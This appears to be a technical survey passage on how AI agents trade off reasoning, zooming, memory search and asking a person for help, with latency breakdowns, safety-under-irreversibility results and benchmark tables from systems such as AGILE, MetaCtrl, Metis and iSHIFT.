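When the agent asked a question, its timing was right in 93.5% of cases. But the paper's combined timing score implies that it asked only roughly 45% of the questions it should have. The high success rate despite so many missed questions may be due to the use of fixed recordings, in which later steps can include the answer even if the agent never asked. In live software, an agent that failed to ask about the delivery method would have to continue without knowing it.

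### When a mistake can't be undone

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by making mistakes, which works in a practice copy of accounting software but not with real payments. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines what an agent can guarantee when some mistakes are irreversible. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor.

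An action that is 99.9% safe seems acceptable once, but the chance of taking it 10,000 times without a catastrophe is about 0.005%. Plaut and colleagues use this compounding of risk to prove that no method can be safe in general if the agent asks its mentor for help less and less often. They construct a world with so many unrelated kinds of situation that the agent can't ask about most of them and has to guess. It almost certainly causes a catastrophe eventually, even though the mentor never would.

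They then prove a positive result under further assumptions. If the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The mentor's behavior must also follow a pattern simple enough to learn, from a general class of patterns that the agent knows. The agent asks at random now and then to learn which pattern fits the mentor. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that it hasn't seen the mentor take in a similar situation. An invoice agent following this method would ask before paying a foreign supplier for the first time, however confident it was.

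As the number of steps grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approaches zero. This guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so it has little value if the mentor is careless. For example, asking would no longer be safe if the mentor were a bookkeeper who approved everything after the fiftieth question.

The guaranteed decline in questions can also be extremely slow. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of steps with a question falls roughly as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. Reducing the bound tenfold takes a million times as many steps with one number, and $10^{42}$ times as many with ten. A screenshot takes far more than ten numbers to describe, so the bound would fall even more slowly for an agent that works from screenshots. These are worst-case bounds, though, and a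 real agent might do much better.

The 2024 result covers only safety and doesn't require the agent to get anything done. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend it to tasks where actions change what happens next and the agent can't start over. They prove that an agent can come close to earning a high reward while asking less often over time, again by applying what the mentor teaches in one situation to similar ones.

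### How often deployed agents ask

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) studies real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026, so it predates the current models. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. According to Cosmic, a software company that discusses the study, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

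In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, these were the most common reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but the study doesn't measure whether these questions came at the right time or improved the result. The most common reason people interrupted (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Claude Code could perhaps have asked for some of that context first.

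People also changed how they supervised the agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. These data can't rule out that some users also grew tired of approving routine steps.

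A separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models suggests that permission requests could be rare. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked permission only before those would interrupt someone about once every 125 actions. Claude itself classified the actions. Almost half came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo, so an agent that pays invoices would have to ask more often.

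## Why fewer tokens do not always mean less waiting

Most of the experiments so far measure effort in tokens, but a person waiting for an invoice to go through notices how long it takes. Using fewer tokens may save little time, because much of each step is spent on things other than generating them.

### Where the time in a step goes

The time for one step of a computer-use agent is roughly

$$T = T_{\text{capture}} + T_{\text{read}} + n\tau + T_{\text{tools}} + T_{\text{app}}$$

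The software captures the screen, and the model reads the image with the rest of its context. The model then generates $n$ tokens, including its reasoning, at $\tau$ seconds each. $T_{\text{tools}}$ is the time for any zoom or memory search, and $T_{\text{app}}$ is the wait for the application to respond to a click. Asking the user a question adds another wait, which can be longer than all the rest.

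Hu and colleagues estimate that everything outside the model commonly takes 0.5 to 2 seconds per step. On a desktop virtual machine, rendering and capturing the screen takes 0.5 to 2 seconds, and extracting a structured description of it takes another 0.1 to 1 second. Waits for files and applications vary. On self-hosted copies of websites, rendering takes 0.3 to 1 second, the network and server take 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, and extracting the page's structure takes 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and some of the operations overlap.

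Writing tokens takes far longer than reading them, because a model can read many at once. Bai and colleagues report that when the input to SecAgent, a phone agent, grew from 2,239 to 3,642 tokens, the time before the first output token rose from 0.11 to 0.22 seconds. The agent wrote between 122 and 140 tokens per second, so writing those 1,400 extra tokens would have taken more than ten seconds.

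Suppose one step of the invoice task takes three seconds: 0.6 for capturing the screen, 0.2 for reading, 1 for generating reasoning, 0.2 for a tool call and 1 for the accounting software. Halving the reasoning tokens would save half a second, a sixth of the wait, and removing the reasoning entirely would save only a third. If the agent makes more mistakes with half the reasoning and needs over 20% more steps, the user waits longer than before, because twelve steps of 2.5 seconds take as long as ten steps of three seconds.

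The share of time that goes to the model varies widely. V-Droid, a phone agent in the survey by Bai and colleagues, takes 0.7 seconds per decision but 4.3 seconds per step, so even an instant decision would shorten the step by only 16%. By contrast, in OSWorld-Human, a 2025 study of desktop agents that they also cite, reflection took 76% to 96% of the time for a task. Those agents also used 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as people did. Reasoning less often would probably have saved them a lot of time, as long as it didn't add more steps.

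### What the measured trade-offs look like

ActionEngine, another system in the survey, turns repeated interface actions into programs. It cut input tokens by 87%, from 62,300 to 8,100, and model calls from 10.2 to 1.8, but the time per task fell only by half, from 237.5 to 118.3 seconds. ST-Lite compresses the data a model keeps about earlier input. It made generation 2.45 times as fast but the whole process only 1.4 times as fast, because reading the input took as long as before. These speedups imply that generation originally took slightly less than half the total time.

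Waiting time can also rise while token use stays about the same. CORE splits the work between a model on the user's device and one in the cloud, so that less of the screen leaves the device. It used between 6% fewer and 15% more cloud tokens than its baseline, but took 52% to 66% longer.

Extra reasoning can add seconds to a single click. *Think Twice, Click Once* (Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a fast and a slow way of finding a target on the screen, and reports that the slow way raises processing time from 2.6 to 5.4 seconds. An agent that used the slow way for a quarter of its clicks would average 3.3 seconds per click.

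Most papers don't provide enough information for such comparisons. Of the 66 papers in the survey's tables, 53 have no figure listed for how long the agent takes or how fast it runs, and one more has only a partial figure. Some of the 53 are benchmarks or older systems, and a few may report times that the tables leave out, but others are papers whose main result is a saving. For example, GUI-G1 writes 37 to 39 tokens per click and InfiGUI-R1 writes 107 to 114, but the tables list no time for either. At SecAgent's speed, the difference would be about half a second per click.

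Bai and colleagues add that papers often don't report work moved elsewhere, such as calls to a second model that checks each action. In LongHorizonUI, an agent for long tasks, changing the checking model cut the time per step from 8.26 seconds to between 5.74 and 6.59 seconds.

### The time it takes to decide

A separate controller can reduce the amount of reasoning, but it also has to read the situation and choose what to do. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter controller that runs beside a larger reasoning model. The main model pauses at the ends of paragraphs, and the controller reads the text written so far. The controller can then let the main model continue, or add a short instruction to its text telling it to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or conclude.

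GRPO trains only the controller. A wrong answer earns −1, and a correct one earns between 1 and 1.5, depending on its length compared with the other correct answers in the group. Length counts only the main model's tokens, so the reward doesn't penalize the time the controller itself takes. Finding out whether the controller makes answers faster therefore requires timing the two models together.

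Wen and colleagues did this for two Qwen3 models on MATH500 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Without the controller, the main model ran on one GPU, the type of processor that runs these models. With it, the main model and the controller either shared one GPU or ran on separate ones. The ranges for separate GPUs cover three settings for how much memory the controller could use.

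| Main model and test | Tokens saved | Time without controller | Separate GPUs | One shared GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, MATH500 | 53.4% | 31.6 s | 15.4–16.2 s | 16.0 s |
| 8 billion parameters, GPQA | 62.5% | 81.3 s | 23.8–24.3 s | 21.7 s |
| 14 billion parameters, MATH500 | 59.0% | 45.2 s | 20.6–21.2 s | 20.8 s |
| 14 billion parameters, GPQA | 62.4% | 95.8 s | 36.7–39.7 s | 33.3 s |

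Accuracy also rose in all four cases. The shared GPU gives the fairer comparison of times, because using separate GPUs doubles the hardware. Sharing a GPU made little difference here and was slightly faster on GPQA, which suggests that some of the variation between settings is noise. On AMC, another mathematics test, the larger model took 100.9 seconds without the controller, 48.2 with it on a shared GPU, and 38.8 with it in the best setting.

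On MATH500, time fell by slightly less than tokens. With the controller, the smaller model wrote 2,294 tokens per answer, which would take about 14.7 seconds at its original speed, so the controller seems to have added a little over a second on the shared GPU. On GPQA, time fell by more than tokens. The original answers there were much longer, and the smaller model wrote them at about 115 tokens per second, compared with 156 on MATH500. Removing a token from a long answer may therefore save more time than removing one from a short answer.

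In the settings that Wen and colleagues analysed, the controller let the main model continue without changing anything in 62% to 87% of cases. Timing also matters. When they called the controller every 300 tokens instead of at the ends of paragraphs, the main model's output was 15% to 187% longer than with no controller across all five tests.

If a controller adds a second of delay, it can easily save more time than that on a 30-second answer, but not on a three-second click. Wen and colleagues didn't test agents that operate a screen. If thinking before a click takes one second and a controller can safely skip it 40% of the time, the average saving is 0.4 seconds per click, so the controller must decide in less than 0.4 seconds to reduce waiting. Otherwise a fixed rule may be faster, as it was for cropping in GUI-C².

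### How a slow tool changes the best policy

An agent can check its memory before every action if each search takes a fraction of a millisecond, but checking that often may take too long if each search takes a tenth of a second or more. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) changed only the speed of a memory store and measured how often an agent repeated its own work.

The agent handled 24 security alerts over four turns, six per turn. Half the alerts were reworded duplicates of earlier ones. The agent could see only its last four exchanges, so it forgot much of what it had done. When it decided to investigate an alert, code searched the store for the same investigation and blocked any repeat. These searches could take at most 100 milliseconds per turn in total. If the next search would exceed that limit, the agent went ahead without it.

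The table gives averages over five sets of alerts for each of two models.

| Delay added to each search | Searches that fit, all turns | Redundant investigations of 12, GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8–9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| One retrieval at the start of each turn | – | 0.6 | 0.4 |

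All the extra mistakes came from searches that the agent had no time to make. The slow store never returned a wrong answer. Without any searches, the models still recognised about five of the 12 duplicates.

The last row shows a different policy, which puts the store's contents in the agent's context once per turn. It did much better than checking each action with a slow store, although the comparison slightly favours it, because at 110 milliseconds even one retrieval would exceed the limit. However, the agent can't see anything added to the store later in that turn. On one set of alerts, it repeated up to three investigations. With a fast store, checking every action was the only policy that never led to a repeat.

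The reason is the same as in the value of computation. A search before an action is worth the wait if

$$q\,W > t$$

where $q$ is the chance that the search prevents a wasted action, $W$ is the time that action would waste and $t$ is the time the search takes. When $t$ is tiny, nearly every search is worthwhile. As $t$ grows, the agent should search only when a repeat is likely, or retrieve several records at once.

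By this measure, the 100-millisecond limit was too strict for the slowest store. About 19 searches would have prevented about seven redundant investigations, so $q$ was roughly 0.38. A 110-millisecond search therefore saves time on average if an investigation takes longer than about 0.3 seconds, which it presumably would. A penalty for each second, as in the rewards described earlier, would have let the agent wait about two seconds in total and avoid the repeats. Khan and Lipizzi also tried higher limits, but at 500 milliseconds per turn, GPT-5-nano still repeated 1.6 investigations because about four of the searches didn't fit.

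Where the software runs can affect the wait more than how often the agent searches. A search by meaning first converts the query into a list of numbers. Khan and Lipizzi found that this took about 200 to 400 milliseconds over a network, but 0.03 milliseconds with a small model on the same machine. A complete search using that model and a local store, which Khan develops, took about 0.04 milliseconds.

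The check was fixed code, but the lesson also applies to a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Suppose the invoice agent learns to search its payment records before every payment because searches are fast in training. It will probably keep doing so at a company where each search takes two seconds, unless its input includes the delay. When searches are slow, it might do better to load the day's payments once, although it would then miss any invoice a colleague paid after that.

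### When the world moves while the agent thinks

An invoice usually stays the same while the agent thinks, so a delay only makes someone wait. But in an online auction or a ticket sale, a delay can make the right action useless. Training for these tasks needs no separate penalty for time, because an agent that acts too late fails the task.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 50 tasks, with the clock running while they thought. Thirty of the tasks are on simulated websites and 20 are in games. For example, the agent has to win an auction without exceeding a price limit, or reserve a cinema seat before someone else takes it. The best success rate was 44%. GPT-6 Astra was the most reliable model, and it completed only 36% of the tasks in all three of its attempts.

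Some of the tasks are hard even without time pressure, so the test was repeated with the clock paused while the models were thinking. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of tasks with the clock paused and 14% with it running. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 70% to 24%.

A running clock also penalises a model for slow servers. To remove that effect, Tang and colleagues used a clock that advances one second for every 64 tokens the model generates. They also compared low and high reasoning effort.

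| Model and clock | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, clock paused | 62% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5, clock advances with tokens | 44% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, clock paused | 42% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, real time | 16% | 8% |
| Kimi-K3, clock advances with tokens | 24% | 36% |

More reasoning helped all six models in this comparison when the clock was paused. When the clock ran while they reasoned, more reasoning helped some models and hurt others, so always reasoning less is not the solution. In a board game with a limit of ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning mentioned the deadline but then kept rechecking coordinates. Its first move took 1,501 tokens and 12.5 seconds.

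A language model reviewed 2,326 failed attempts and attributed 19% to thinking for the wrong length of time, 13% to misjudging whether to act or wait, and 9% to missing a change on the screen. Speed alone wasn't enough, since the model Jev 1.13 answered in less than a second but succeeded in all three attempts on only 8% of tasks.

One response is to run two processes at once. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) introduces *AgileThinker*, which combines a planner that reasons at length with a fast process that can act in the meantime. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), Schneider, Schneider and colleagues instead use GRPO to teach a single model when to stop thinking. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on versions of the video games Frogger and Snake. The game moves on after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model has chosen an action. The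 reward depends only on progress in the game, with no penalty for tokens.

Two further changes helped. New positions appear in the model's context while it is still reasoning, so it doesn't finish a plan for cars that have already moved. The game also starts slowly in training, with 1,600 tokens between moves, and gradually speeds up. In Snake, with 100 tokens between moves, a model trained with the game paused earned 0.03 of the maximum reward. Training with the game running raised this to 0.54. Adding new positions during reasoning raised it to 0.57, and speeding up the game gradually raised it to 0.90.

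The next table shows the share of games won in a version of Frogger that none of the models had trained on, where the frog must cross the road and return. The model with a fixed cap has to act before the game moves on, even when the situation needs more thinking.

| Tokens between moves | Trained with the game paused | Fixed cap on reasoning | Learns when to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
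| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

With 50 tokens between moves, the model trained with the game paused lost every game because a car hit the frog while the model was thinking. The capped model always acted in time but made a fatal move in 75.8% of games. The model that learned when to act lost 19.0% of games by waiting and 11.7% through bad moves. With 400 tokens between moves, the capped model did slightly better than the one that learned when to act, so learning when to act helps mainly when there is little time between moves.

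Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model in two simple games and measured time in tokens rather than seconds. Their training also requires control over how fast the environment moves, which a developer could have in a practice auction but not in a live one.

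## Choosing among the four with one policy

An agent that has learned separately when to think, zoom, search its memory and ask can still use its effort badly, because each choice changes how useful the others are. If last month's record shows the supplier's account, the agent has no reason to ask the user about it. If zooming in makes the total legible, the agent doesn't need to add up the invoice lines. All four also take up some of the limited time before the payment is due.

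Suppose the invoice agent has to pay one of two accounts that seem equally likely to be right. Thinking, zooming, searching and asking each have some chance of revealing the right account, and the agent can tell whether they have. If it still doesn't know, it guesses. The reward is 1 for paying the right account and 0 for paying the wrong one. The figures in this table are invented.

| Choice | Price | Chance of settling the question | Correct payments with this choice alone | Average reward |
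|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | 0 | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Think | 0.05 | 20% | 60% | 0.55 |
| Zoom | 0.02 | 50% | 75% | 0.73 |
| Search memory | 0.03 | 60% | 80% | 0.77 |
| Ask the user | 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |

Each of the four choices earns more reward than paying immediately, so four controllers, each trained with the other three choices disabled, would all learn to use their own choice. An agent that followed all four would always pay correctly, but using all four would deduct 0.30 from its reward, leaving 0.70, which is less than it would earn by only zooming.

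A better plan is to zoom, search only if the zoom fails, and ask only if the search fails too. If the chances of success are independent, the expected reward is 1 − 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.03 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.925, and the user has to answer a question on a fifth of the invoices. The plan leaves out thinking because, once the zoom and the search have failed, thinking has a 20% chance of avoiding the 0.20 penalty for asking. This reduces the expected penalty by 0.04, which is less than the 0.05 penalty for thinking.

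Now suppose the payment is due in ten minutes and the user takes an hour to reply. An answer would come too late, so thinking after the zoom and the search have failed raises the chance of a correct payment from 50% to 60%. This adds 0.10 to the expected reward, twice the penalty for thinking. A controller for thinking therefore needs information about whether the user is available. The rule for searching again while waiting for an answer covers only one pair of the four actions.

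### Memory, search and paid advice in AGILE

*AGILE* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2024), one of the earliest systems to learn several of these choices together, answers shoppers' questions about products. It is built around a single language model with 13 billion parameters. The model can write a function's name like any other token, and a program then runs the function and adds the result to the context. The functions include retrieving memory, searching a product database, asking a human expert, storing something in memory and submitting an answer.

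In one example, a customer asks whether a camera case is suitable for macro photography. The agent asks the expert, who replies that the case has no tripod attachment, which macro photography needs for stability. The agent reflects on the reply and stores a general lesson about cases without tripod mounts. Several questions later, another customer asks about using a case with a remote shutter, and the agent answers from memory without asking the expert again.

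The reward for each question is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - c \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{asked}]$$

where $c$ is the price of advice, 0.3 in most of the experiments. The expert's reply is always the dataset's correct answer, so a question earns 1, 0.7 or 0. If only the current question mattered, the agent should ask whenever it was less than 70% sure. But a stored reply may also help with later questions, so asking can be worthwhile even when the agent is surer than that. Retrieving memory and searching for products are free.

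The model learned first by imitation and then through PPO. The table gives results for six groups of products that were not in the training data. The agent started each group with an empty memory.

| Version of the agent | Asked the expert | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 23.3% | 85.4% | 0.784 |
| Imitation only, no PPO | 25.6% | 84.3% | 0.766 |
| No reflection | 27.0% | 85.2% | 0.771 |
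| No memory | 40.7% | 87.6% | 0.754 |
| No product search | 49.2% | 86.4% | 0.717 |
| Never asks | 0% | 74.7% | 0.747 |
| Asks equally often, but only at the start | 23.3% | 81.2% | 0.742 |

The agent asked far more often when it had no memory or no product search. Its accuracy rose slightly because the expert is never wrong, but the extra questions lowered its average reward. An agent that learned when to ask before it had a memory would probably ask too often once it got one.

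Timing also mattered, since an agent that asked all its questions at the start earned slightly less reward than one that never asked. PPO added only 0.018 to the average reward, so most of the skill came from imitation.

A higher penalty for asking for help made the agent ask less often. At a penalty of 0.5, it almost never asked, and at 0.1 it asked often enough to answer nearly everything correctly. At 0.3, it asked less and less often as it worked through more questions, probably because its memory was filling up.

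Feng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter version on medical exam questions, with a penalty of 0.4 for asking. It asked for advice on 31.6% of the questions and got 85.2% of all questions right, compared with 62.0% for a version that couldn't ask. Each request corrected 0.73 errors on average. Asking at random would have corrected about 0.38, since the version without advice was wrong 38% of the time. Some of this difference may come from stored replies that helped with later questions.

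AGILE learns when to retrieve from memory and when to ask an expert, but it works only with text, so it never has to look closer at an image. It reflects after the expert replies, to extract a lesson, so it doesn't learn when to reason for longer before answering.

Later systems have mostly combined other choices. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) does combine memory with asking for help, but it doesn't train the model. When its agent fails a task, it consults a series of sources, with a simulated human expert as the last resort, and stores what it learns.

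### Rewarding accuracy and efficiency separately

Metis is an April 2026 agent that Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained from an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model in *Act Wisely*. It runs code to crop images and do calculations, and has separate tools for searching for outside text and images. The researchers wanted to reduce unnecessary tool calls, because earlier agents often called tools on more than 80% of questions, including ones they could answer from the image alone.

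Their method, HDPO, gives each rollout two advantages. The accuracy advantage is the usual GRPO comparison across the whole group. The efficiency advantage uses only correct rollouts, each of which receives

$$r_i^{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{T_i + 1}$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tool calls. A correct answer without tools gets 1, one with a single call gets 0.5, and one with three calls gets 0.25. HDPO compares these values only with those of other correct rollouts for the same question. If fewer than two rollouts are correct, the efficiency advantage is zero. Training then adds the two signals, with a weight of 1 for accuracy and 0.15 for efficiency.

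For a group of four rollouts, ignoring the small reward for correct formatting, this gives:

| Rollout | Accuracy advantage | Efficiency advantage | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no tool calls | +0.58 | +1.34 | +0.78 |
| Correct, one call | +0.58 | −0.27 | +0.54 |
| Correct, three calls | +0.58 | −1.07 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, no tool calls | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

A wrong answer gains nothing from being quick, and a correct answer with three calls still gets a positive total. If all four rollouts were correct, only the efficiency signal would remain, but its weight of 0.15 would keep it small. This limits the normalization problem, in which a tiny penalty dominates training once every rollout succeeds. Yan and colleagues are more concerned about the opposite problem. When some rollouts fail, a small penalty inside a single combined reward hardly changes the advantages, so the model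 keeps overusing its tools.

HDPO's weights implicitly penalize tool calls, though the method sets no fixed penalty. In a large group where half the rollouts make one call and the model answers correctly about half the time, training favors the call only if it raises the success rate by more than about 7.5 percentage points. If the model succeeds only a tenth of the time, a gain of about one point is enough. The method therefore requires a smaller gain from tools on hard questions, where efficient successes are rare.

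The next table compares different weights with the same starting model and training data. V* and the two HR-Bench tests require finding small details in images, CharXiv tests reasoning about scientific charts, and MathVista tests mathematics with images.

| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | CharXiv | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 46.3 | 76.3 |
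| GRPO, accuracy only | 88.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
| HDPO, weight 0.10 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
| HDPO, weight 0.15 | 91.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| HDPO, weight 0.20 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

With a weight of 0.15, HDPO was more accurate than ordinary GRPO on all five tests. In the comparison that Yan and colleagues highlight, tool use fell from 98% to 2%. This shows that most of the calls were unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence that Metis picks the right moments to use a tool. If an agent uses tools on 2% of questions, those questions can account for at most two points of its accuracy, so the rest of any gain must come from better direct answers. A version of Metis that never uses tools would have been a useful baseline.

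The effect on search is less clear than on cropping. Search questions made up 36% of the reinforcement learning data, but the main accuracy tests cover images, documents and mathematics, so they don't show whether Metis still searches when it needs an outside fact.

In *ViBES* (Ganguly, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent trained with no penalty for tool calls learned to search better, but it kept calling tools after it had all the evidence. The agent searches a collection of images and text, opens records and crops images, with at most ten calls per question. GRPO rewards it for a correct answer and for finding the records that people had marked as relevant. On one test, the trained 8-billion-parameter agent found 64.4% of those records within three calls, while the untrained model found 61.7% within ten. But the trained agent made between 5.8 and 8.4 calls per question on average, and processed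 10 to 19 times as many prompt tokens as a system that searches once and answers.

The agent can make ten calls in total, but its separate limits of three searches, three record views and four crops also add up to ten, so it can use every crop without giving up a search. An agent learns to trade one kind of effort against another only if using one leaves less for the others, or if each use reduces the reward.

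### Fast and slow taps on a phone

iSHIFT, a phone and web agent from December 2025, combines internal reasoning with closer looking. Mehrotra, Bonthu and colleagues (2025), in *iSHIFT*, built it from a model with about 2.5 billion parameters. Before each action, the model produces eight latent thinking tokens, which are internal vectors rather than words. It then either acts immediately or writes a special token that sends the screenshot through a second image encoder, which captures finer detail.

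The agent learns this choice entirely from labeled examples, without reinforcement learning. A rule labels a recorded action as slow if it needs screen coordinates, as a tap does, and adds the closer look to that example. It labels other actions, such as swipes, as fast. The labels therefore don't depend on whether a closer look would have helped the agent, so even a tap on a huge button is labeled slow, and a swipe that depends on reading small text is labeled fast.

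Mehrotra and colleagues compared the agent with versions that always take the fast or the slow path. Each cell gives the percentage of actions that matched the recordings, with the runtime in brackets.

| Android test set | Always fast | Always slow | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 66.6% (2,093 ms) | 68.2% (2,331 ms) | 70.6% (2,229 ms) |
| Single | 82.6% (2,046 ms) | 85.3% (2,323 ms) | 86.0% (2,263 ms) |

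Choosing when to look closer was more accurate than either fixed path, but it saved only 60 to 102 milliseconds over always looking closer. Part of the accuracy gain may come from the labeling rule, which ties closer looking to taps, so deciding to look also helps determine the type of the next action. In one example, the version that always looked closer declared a task complete when it should have tapped the screen.

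The ablations suggest that the gains from thinking and looking closer overlap. The original model scored 67.2 across five Android test sets. Adding only the thinking tokens raised the score by 5.3 points, and adding only the closer look raised it by 5.5. Always using both raised it by 7.3, well below the 10.8-point sum of the separate gains. Some of the overlap may come from training on the same task, which would help both versions. The full agent also scored lower with sixteen thinking tokens (74.1) than with eight (76.3).

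iSHIFT learns only whether to look closer. It always produces the same number of thinking tokens, even though its name refers to slow and fast inference.

### One policy, a controller or a hierarchy

AGILE, Metis, ViBES and iSHIFT all use a single policy, in which the model that does the task also writes the token that triggers a search, zoom or question. That model has the full context when it chooses, and the user doesn't have to wait for a second model. Training can also improve how the model uses the results, which matters because zooming in doesn't help an agent that ignores what it sees. However, changing the penalty for using an option usually means retraining the whole model. The four choices also compete within one policy, so training can make the model stop using an option that is only occasionally useful.

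A separate controller takes less compute to train and can leave the main model unchanged, as PORA's does. Fayyazi and Akrami (2026) built one in *Proof-of-Perception* for questions about documents, charts and sets of images. Their system first writes a plan of small operations, such as reading some text or combining two results. Each operation returns a set of plausible answers instead of a single guess. For a blurred invoice total, the set might contain €1,360 and €1,860.

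The system calibrates these sets to include the right answer about 90% of the time. For reading text, it can score each candidate as one minus the probability the model gives it. It then calculates this score for the correct answer to each calibration example. With 99 examples, the threshold for 90% is the 90th smallest score, and a new set contains every candidate that scores no higher. In practice, the system considers only candidates that the model proposes and limits the size of each set. The 90% is an average over inputs similar to the calibration examples, so the set for an unusual invoice may leave out the right total.

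The controller receives the size of each set and the budget used so far, then chooses whether to accept the set, retry at higher resolution, expand the plan with further operations, or give up. A tool call uses one unit of budget, a high-resolution retry uses two, and combining results uses a quarter. The default budget is 16 units per question. A policy-gradient method trains the controller by making choices that earned more reward more likely, with penalties for errors and for each unit used.

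On DocVQA, a test on scanned documents, the system got 78.6% of answers exactly right and used 11.2 units on average. The best system it was compared with got 75.0% and used 13.9. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the calibrated sets. Removing them lowered the score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, from 72.9 to 69.8. Replacing the learned controller with a fixed rule that retried twice when confidence was low lowered the score only to 72.1. The rule used 18% more budget, so the controller mainly saved computation.

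A controller can choose only from the actions its designer gives it. MetaCtrl, the controller from Wen and colleagues, can cut the main model's reasoning short but can't make it check a record. Training only the controller also won't fix a main model that is bad at using what it finds.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, September 2026) tests a hierarchy in which a manager decides what work to do next and gives it to workers. Each cycle has four stages. The manager assesses what the run has produced, proposes what to do next, evaluates the proposals against the remaining budget, and dispatches a worker with the earlier results that worker needs. It keeps a short summary of the run and can look up the full results. In the comparison system, called direct control, a manager with the same workers chooses each action in a single call, with the whole history in its context.

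Both systems had the same limit on model calls, and the manager's own calls counted towards it. Dahal and colleagues ran them with three models on four benchmarks, and at the main budgets the four-stage manager scored higher in all 12 comparisons. The table gives the percentage of tests passed on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and its behavior.

| Model and type of control | Limit of 400 calls | Limit of 1,200 calls |
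|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, four-stage manager | 64.1 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.5, direct control | about 64 | 63.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, four-stage manager | 56.6 | 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct control | 62.7 | 65.3 |

Although the call limits were equal, direct control with GPT-5.5 stopped after using about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while the four-stage manager used nearly all of its calls with every model. Some of the manager's advantage may come from continuing to work. But the extra work can't explain all of it, because direct control with Opus 4.8 gained only 2.6 points when it doubled its calls between the two limits. Calls also vary in length, so the comparison doesn't show which system was cheaper or faster.

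The manager's extra stages use resources, and with Opus 4.8 at the smaller limit, they didn't improve results enough to justify that use. On chess problems, the four-stage manager did worse than direct control, apparently because further checking sometimes overturned a correct answer. Neither manager received any training for these experiments, so the results compare ways of organizing an agent and don't show what reinforcement learning would add.

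An agent that operates a screen would be far too slow if it went through four stages before every click. A manager might instead plan the work on a whole invoice and leave the clicks to a fast worker. Hu and colleagues report that written reasoning made click positions less accurate in experiments with two grounding systems, GUI-G² and InfiGUI-G1. This is a reason to separate planning from clicking, though they consider the split useful only for some tasks. Such a hierarchy is also hard to learn from screenshots. According to *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces* (2025), a screen has no clear structure from which a manager could discover useful subgoals, and workers rarely get informative rewards. Earlier attempts relied on hand-written subtasks or on frequent, specially designed rewards.

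A single policy seems the best starting point for the four choices, because they all depend on what the agent already knows. However, none of these experiments compares the three designs on the same task with the same model.

### What each system covers

As of December 2026, no published system appears to learn all four choices under one budget. The table lists what each system in this section can choose.

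| System | Think | Look closer | Retrieve from memory | Ask a person | Training | Limit or price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE | Only to extract lessons | No | Yes | Yes | Imitation, then PPO | Price on asking |
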